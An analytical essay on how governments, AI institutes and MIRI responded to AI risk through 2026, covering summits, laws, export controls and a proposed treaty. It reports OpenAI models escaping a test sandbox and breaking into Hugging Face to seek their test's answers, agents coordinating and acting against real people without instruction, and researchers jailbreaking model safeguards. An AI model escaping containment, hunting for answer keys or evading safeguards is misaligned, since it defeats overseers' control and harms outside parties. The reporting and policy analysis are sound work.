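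Governments also had advantages they lack with AI. A small number of companies made the gases, and substitutes were on the way, so DuPont, the largest producer, came to support limits. Treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and they paid poorer countries to switch. AI also has few leading producers, but nobody has a harmless substitute that would earn them as much. In a remark quoted under Soares's post, Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about AI if more powerful systems produced no more wealth and the button that destroyed the world "was clearly labeled".

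### Governments notice AI

The record of government response to AI since 2023 looks quite different depending on whether "response" means noticing the danger, acting on it, or doing something that would prevent a catastrophe.

Governments noticed the risks within a year of ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through problems controlling it. Britain also set up a public body to test advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul, in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a stated limit.

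Governments then focused less on safety. France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told it, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement, which a British spokesman said did not sufficiently address national security or offer enough clarity on global governance. India named the next summit, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. Companies also retreated from the Seoul promise. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

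Muehlhauser's argument assumes that governments need to notice AI risk only once, but ministers change, and a new government may have other priorities. The summits were the easiest kind of response, since a declaration does not require its signatories to do anything, yet even the summits' focus had shifted away from safety within fifteen months.

### Laws in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union went further by passing a law, the AI Act of 2024. It places special duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that the leading systems exceed. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

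Most of the delays to the EU's AI Act affect parts that are not about catastrophic risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The code of practice for the most capable models, which is the part relevant to catastrophic risk, came out only about two months late. People worried about discrimination in hiring therefore have good reason to be disappointed in the Act so far, while people worried about catastrophe have less. However, the Act mostly does not regulate the research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market.

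In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut the models down, and barred the developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In 2025 he signed a second bill by Wiener that also applies only to developers of the most powerful models but requires less of them. KQED reports that Wiener softened it to overcome the industry's objections. Developers now have to publish their safety plans and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

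Meanwhile, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a provision that would have overridden state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Two weeks later, Trump signed an order intended to discourage such laws and seek a single, lighter federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Whether "the government" will respond therefore depends on several governments that may be working against each other.

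### Two models go offline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House, which had opposed regulating AI, prepared an executive order. It invited the heads of AI companies to a signing in late May, then abruptly called it off (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The abandoned draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before other partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. On June 2 Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

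Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using secret tests of their ability to hack. Developers may then choose to share those models before release. The order expressly rules out licensing requirements. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had briefly considered licensing but, unlike most of the public, still had little appetite for regulation.

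That interpretation held up for ten days. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

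The government acted in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and induced it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the company's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, the government removed one model from the market and left several others available that could do the same thing.

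Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its models, along with staff to help test them. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and Fable returned on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the frontier was back where it had been before the government intervened.

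The threat still had an effect. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after getting approval in July. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing under another name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view in June. Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. When Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

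The legal basis is shaky. Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a section of the export rules, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and gets an answer. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, done no preparation and hired none of the experts they needed, PYMNTS reported. He called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". Conner worries more about abuse, since a president who approves models in secret could favor a company in which his family has invested.

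The episode does not fully support either side of the 2013 argument. Optimists could then cite governments that had taken odd risks seriously, but none that had stopped a profitable industry's product because of AI risk. A government has now done so, three days after release and without a new law, but it acted over hacking by hostile users and relented in under three weeks. The critic of Soares would also have predicted Khan's complaint, because the officials had no workable response ready when they became alarmed.

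### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next alarm concerned loss of control more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. It confined them to a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through the company's research computers until they reached one that was online. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

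Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. According to KQED, it detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

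California's new law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it anyway. Developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. According to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that a model escaped its containment, and nobody in government can tell how often it has happened elsewhere. This complicates the idea of a visible signal, because the public learned of this incident through a victim who noticed it and two companies that chose to talk about it.

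The response was quick and came mostly from the states. On August 4 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird's office called the company's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe an imminent risk to the states. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24, according to its attorney general, Steve Marshall (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

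California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested its models in a flawed way without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). Public nuisance is an old kind of claim that states have brought over pollution and opioids.

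A warning shot did change something, since a leading company slowed its own work after an accident. A commenter under Soares's post had shared a prediction market that put the chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 at 7%. The accident and slowdown look very much like such an event. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

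*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers one explanation for the form the response took. ChatGPT prompted the paper's author to act, but only because years of thinking had already settled what such an event would mean. Several earlier warning shots failed because even experts could not agree on what they were seeing. On this view, an accident prompts action from people who have prepared for it. The attorneys general had prepared, in the sense that they had spent a year defending their right to police AI and could use existing laws against dangerous products and misleading claims, which they did. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deliberate preparation, especially for ambiguous accidents. Early writers on AI safety assumed that things would go from fine to hopeless too quickly for any warning, so almost nobody worked out what to do with one.

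A warning shot can also backfire, because an accident that shows how powerful AI is may persuade a government that it must have the most powerful AI first, as Yudkowsky feared in 2021.

### Would any of it prevent a catastrophe?

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. No government had warned of runaway self-improvement so plainly at that level. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

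The main doubt about the case for hope is now whether governments will take the right kind of action, rather than whether they will notice the danger and act. If the danger is a system that its own developers cannot control, a law to prevent it has to apply while the system is still inside the company, cover every developer who could build one, and give someone the power to order the work to stop.

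| Measure | What it lets officials do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand risk assessments; restrict or recall a model sold in Europe | Most research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| California's 2025 law | Collect safety plans and reports of the worst incidents | Escapes that injure nobody; any power to halt a model |
| June 2026 order | Test a model for up to 30 days before partners get it | Companies that decline; dangers other than hacking |
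| Export controls on Anthropic | Cut off a model's users overnight | Work by American staff inside the company; foreign developers |
| State lawsuits | Ask a court to punish or restrain one company after an accident | Accidents that nobody discloses; the first accident that is fatal |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing until nations agree to it | Anything its members decline to accept |

None of these would have stopped the July test at OpenAI. The June order was already six weeks old, but OpenAI had not released one of the models that escaped to anyone, so a rule about access before release did not apply to it in time. Bills in Congress might fill some of the gaps. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes one that would require independent audits and security tests of the leading systems, and another that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional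 leaders about serious incidents. These would give officials much better information, but neither, as described there, would let an official end a training run.

The lawsuits may have more effect than the table suggests. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend more on avoiding them, even before any court rules. But a fine only deters a company that will still exist to pay it, and liability works badly against a catastrophe that would destroy the courts. Miller illustrates this in *Singularity Rising* with a bet on a horse. If the world ends when the horse loses, the gambler need only consider what happens if it wins.

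### What each side should concede

A pessimist like Soares should concede that warning signs appeared over several years and were clear enough that officials of both American parties acted on them. The case for hope has held up well on this point, although a sudden jump from here could still take everyone by surprise. Muehlhauser's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without warning was reasonable in 2013. The pessimist should also stop predicting a government's actions from its stated ideology, since an administration that campaigned against AI regulation ended up deciding which models the public could use. Altman's 2015 belief that nobody could stop the development of AI needs to be narrowed, now that one letter from the Commerce Department has taken the most capable public model offline worldwide.

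Most of this action addressed the wrong danger, came after the event, or was easy to undo. The government that moved fastest was worried about foreign hackers and had no published standard for when to stop. Summit organizers dropped "safety" from the events' names. California weakened its law before enacting it, and the law did not cover the first serious accident of its kind. Christiano's hope that people would face control problems in order of difficulty looks better after July 2026, because that accident made OpenAI slow down. But OpenAI did not see the attack while it was happening. If the next one is worse and its developer still isn't watching, facing the problems in order of difficulty won't help much.

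The optimist's best remaining argument is the ozone treaty, which began as a half measure and improved. Improving AI rules in the same way would take time, and nobody knows how much there is. The ozone treaty is a poor model if Burnham is right that AI may soon improve itself, because it took 13 years to get from a warning to a weak first treaty. If AI progress is slower, the June order and the California law may turn out to be early versions of adequate rules.

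Whether a government will halt a company's training run on safety grounds, against the company's wishes, would be a much better test of the third step than anything so far. By early December 2026, no government was known to have tried.

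## The UK AI Security Institute, a public body built for AI

To stop a dangerous training run, an official would first need someone who could tell it was dangerous. In June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to take the job. By 2026 the department housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading companies' models before release. AISI described itself in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, as the largest and best-funded team in the world working to understand the risks of advanced AI.

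### Hiring around the rules

The institute began as a taskforce, for which the government set aside £100 million in April 2023. Two months later the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. It modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small group that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with delegated authority so that he could make decisions quickly. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

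That September the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as saying of AI that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this "cannot be true if society is to successfully navigate" such fast progress. That argument is weak, since needing competent officials doesn't produce any. His list of the people he had hired was a better answer. In 11 weeks the taskforce had gone from one researcher with three years' experience of frontier AI to a team with more than 50 years between them. By October his second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150. Years of experience are a crude measure, but the team's expertise was clearly growing. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, who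 had predicted in 2013 that governments would start to worry as powerful AI came closer.

The second report admitted that persuading leading researchers to work for the government was the hardest part, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Companies paid far more and offered more prestige. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer in October 2023, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. One potential recruit told the founders they might hire some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known AI safety researcher. Irving joined as research director a few months later, AISI reported.

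The government narrowed the pay gap by adding a large allowance to the ordinary salary. An advertisement reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer* offers £145,000 at the top technical grade, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The Civil Service Commission, which oversees fair and open recruitment, also let the institute make some urgent appointments as exceptions to the usual process, on condition that the senior ones were made public. The commission has since extended this approach to other organizations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

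The exemptions covered pay and recruitment but not accountability. Ministers answered to Parliament for the taskforce, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did any other team's.

### Testing by invitation

In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions about releasing one.

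The institute's access to models depends on the companies' consent. They promised the taskforce early or priority access in June 2023, but no British law obliges them to keep the promise. The institute also sees less than a company's own staff do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. The institute keeps much of its own research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

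The work the institute does publish has become a useful record. It released its first test results in May 2024 and made its testing software available to everyone. Its later Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The institute also provided the secretariat for the international report on AI safety that Bengio leads.

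On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the subjects for its early tests, so the remit shrank. Research on losing control of AI continued.

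### Twelve runs out of twelve

On December 1, 2026, the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, helped review its security. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for a model to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

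OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded only three times in four would manage twelve in a row about 3% of the time. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer".

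Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out the many limits that the institute listed. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The testers disabled some standard Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. The task was still hard, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, but these flaws mean that the result tells us little about how the models would fare against a large company with alert defenders. However, the institute noted that better tools, larger budgets or a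 human guide might have made the models more effective.

### Which decisions did it change?

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this directly. But OpenAI had already written, before GPT-6 Astra came out, that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. The institute tested a pre-release version on November 10–13 and published about two weeks after the launch. Its finding supported a rating OpenAI had already given, and there is no public sign that it changed the release, which no minister had the power to stop.

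The NCSC responded the same day, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and telling organizations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised technical staff to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

A test earlier in 2026 had more effect on a company. The institute spent six hours developing one method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. However, a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A regulator could have insisted on a working copy before the release.

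### The American twin

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same time. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the two bodies would "work together in lockstep" (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, as in Britain, and AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing* notes that they are not fully public.

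The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office and revoked the Biden order on AI that had guided the institute's work. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign rules that might burden American companies.

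The British and American governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but both kept the institutes. Their survival is some evidence of durability, and the British institute has now outlasted two prime ministers. But neither institute began with a law of its own, so a minister could change its purpose with an announcement. It is also harder for such a body to keep its influence than to survive. The Commerce Department had housed a testing body for more than two years when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, yet it acted on a report from Amazon. The White House order that month let the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to cover. Saif Khan complained that American officials had not hired the experts they needed, which would be harder to say of the British government.

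### One good unit in an ordinary state

Hogarth had reported that a department of 1,500 people contained one relevant expert. He needed to believe only that a prime minister could create one good team and exempt it from the rules that would have ruined it, not that the British state was competent. The Vaccine Taskforce was a sensible precedent. A 2021 parliamentary inquiry praised Britain's vaccine program, even though it ranked the same government's early response to COVID-19 among the country's worst public health failures.

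This is close to what Yudkowsky thought a few people could do when a profession was stuck, so even someone who accepts his low opinion of institutions seems to have a reason to try. But the method needs a powerful sponsor and people willing to earn much less than they could elsewhere, and there are too few of either to use it in every ministry.

The institute also works best where success is easy to see. In its hacking tests, an AI either takes over the simulated network or it doesn't, so a mediocre testing team would soon be found out. Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody could tell real alignment work from bogus work, and hacking tests don't address that.

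Good staff can still make serious mistakes. On July 28, 2026, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organizations without being told to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute disclosed the incident publicly, paused its riskiest tests, and changed how it controls internet access and monitors tests in progress. It resumed most testing at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute responded about as well as an institution can, but the accident was the general kind it exists to warn others about.

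### Measuring without the power to act

One objection is that a body that can only measure danger changes little. Companies can ignore its findings or decline the next test, and it may hesitate to embarrass them if it depends on their goodwill. Leung told TIME that she wanted a body representing the public to make the decisions about AI, but the institute makes none of the important ones.

Muehlhauser's three steps from 2013 give a rough idea of how much this matters. With the partly invented figures used earlier, the chance that things go well is about 32%. Testing that made the warning signals certain would raise it to only 35%. If the evidence from testing also raised the chance that leaders act from 70% to 90%, it would reach 45%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the findings persuade leaders to act.

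Defenders of the institute can reply that governments cannot use powers well without people who understand the technology. The Fable episode supports this argument. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do what had alarmed the Commerce Department, and a trusted public tester could have checked that claim before anyone switched off a product. Companies may also show more to a body they work with voluntarily than to one that can compel them, although nobody has tested this in Britain. The institute would also be the natural core of a regulator if Parliament created one.

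I find the reply convincing as a case for having the institute, but it assumes that the powers will eventually arrive.

The 2023 paper said the institute's findings would inform Britain's rules. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed any by December 2026.

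## MIRI's turn to an international halt

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach to focus on the mathematics of safe AI. For 2026 it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research (Vermeer 2025, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*). The research budget pays for most of its work on how governments could stop AI development. MIRI once hoped that a single careful team would build safe AI first, because it did not expect the rest of the world to cope. It now asks the United States and China to jointly ban superintelligence and enforce the ban worldwide.

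### "Death with Dignity"

In a post on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post's title was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was sincere. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the opening, where Yudkowsky calls it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

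Yudkowsky urged people who agreed with him to work on raising humanity's log odds of survival, which are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who measures progress this way can work hard on a plan that will probably fail, because doubling a tiny chance counts as a great achievement even though humanity still almost certainly dies.

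*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that the slogan was depressing and would make people try less hard. In card games, an out is a card that would still win the hand, and a player who is behind should play as if it were coming. Within a year or so, MIRI had decided that government action was its best remaining option.

### Two changes of belief

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would work mainly on policy and public communication, with research third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

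Bourgon wrote that the difficulties of passing and enforcing such an agreement were so obvious that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in alignment. MIRI had since become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a TIME magazine essay, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

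The update gives no figures for either belief, but hypothetical ones show how the two combine. Suppose MIRI had given alignment a 5% chance of saving the world and a treaty 0.5%, and then revised these to 0.5% and 2%. Revising only the estimate for alignment would have tied the two plans at 0.5%, and revising only the estimate for a treaty would have left alignment ahead by 5% to 2%. MIRI would therefore have changed its strategy only because it revised both.

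The dates support this. MIRI had judged its main research program a failure by December 2020, and it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, writing up its views and arguing with other researchers. Despite its pessimism about alignment, it turned to governments only in 2023, when it saw people listening. The hope seems to explain why MIRI made the change when it did, and its pessimism explains why such a small hope was enough. One defender of the strategy wrote in the comments that without the premise that alignment will come too late, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

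The new evidence about governments was also limited. It showed that officials would listen, which an adequate government must do first, but no government had yet restricted anything. If GPT-4 meant that dangerous AI was closer, governments also had less time to act.

Others doubted the pessimistic half. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Their failure was therefore weak evidence that the problem was hopeless, much as physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Another feared that if alignment research appeared to progress, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She expected more from research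 that could persuade AI companies and scientific advisers than from hoping for major regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI took its case to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, though Vermeer reports that journalists either hailed or dismissed it. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, endorsed it, although Yudkowsky had earlier used a central bank as an example in his case against institutions.

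### Limits on training

Members of Congress had asked MIRI what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared alongside the book. Its writers said they were not policy experts. That November, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban the development of superintelligence. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the working limits apply to computing power, which inspectors can measure. Limits on training are set in arithmetic operations, and limits on chips are set in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI.

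| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | More than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any other training | More than 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Any other training | Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
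| Holding AI chips together or in one network | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

A cluster of sixteen H100s is just small enough to escape monitoring. Its owner could break the approval rule in about a week, by performing 10^22 operations, but would need about two years to perform the 10^24 that would break the ban.

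The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could go on using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale without an exemption, which the agreement allows for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 is ten times higher, and crossing it only brings extra duties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still proposed the same three training limits in May 2026.

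A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the agreement begins, a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations when it began. The agreement therefore also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable, spread training over unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

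American and Chinese officials would check on the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred of them probably matter most. They concede that a few people working on an entirely different kind of AI, with ordinary computers, would be much harder to find.

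### Finding the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and put it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and go on running permitted models. Officials would start from sales records and mandatory reports, then use satellite images, electricity data, informants and inspections. A large data center uses as much power as an aluminum smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none contains a hidden data center.

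Scher and colleagues admit that clusters get harder to find as they get smaller. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The agreement's limit is 16 chips, so it would probably miss some illegal clusters. A few missed clusters would matter less if the research ban held, because small clusters would then stay too weak to train anything dangerous.

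New chips are easier to follow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data center. There they would use cameras, measure power, and rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it accurately. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

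### Enforcement and membership

Under the agreement, members first try diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data center, whether or not the country concerned has joined. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression. Such action must be a last resort except in emergencies and must stop when the threat ends, and members may not use it to take territory or change a government.

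An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the two countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years. Other countries would have a reason to join because only members could buy AI chips. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

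Surprise inspections need the council's approval, and because the council decides by consensus, the current draft would let China block an inspection in China and the United States block one at home. Each would have to rely on its own spies and, if they found something, decide for itself whether to act. MIRI's earlier draft gave more of the checking to a central international body, which would have been untried, while the newer version relies more on existing intelligence agencies.

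The treaty also brings back the unilateralist's curse. Any member may act on evidence it finds credible, and the council reviews the action afterwards, so the state that misreads the evidence most badly may be the one that attacks. Such a treaty moves the destruction of AI chips from one company to states acting under agreed rules. This is much nearer to Critch's pivotal process than to the original pivotal act, but a single government can still decide to take the final step.

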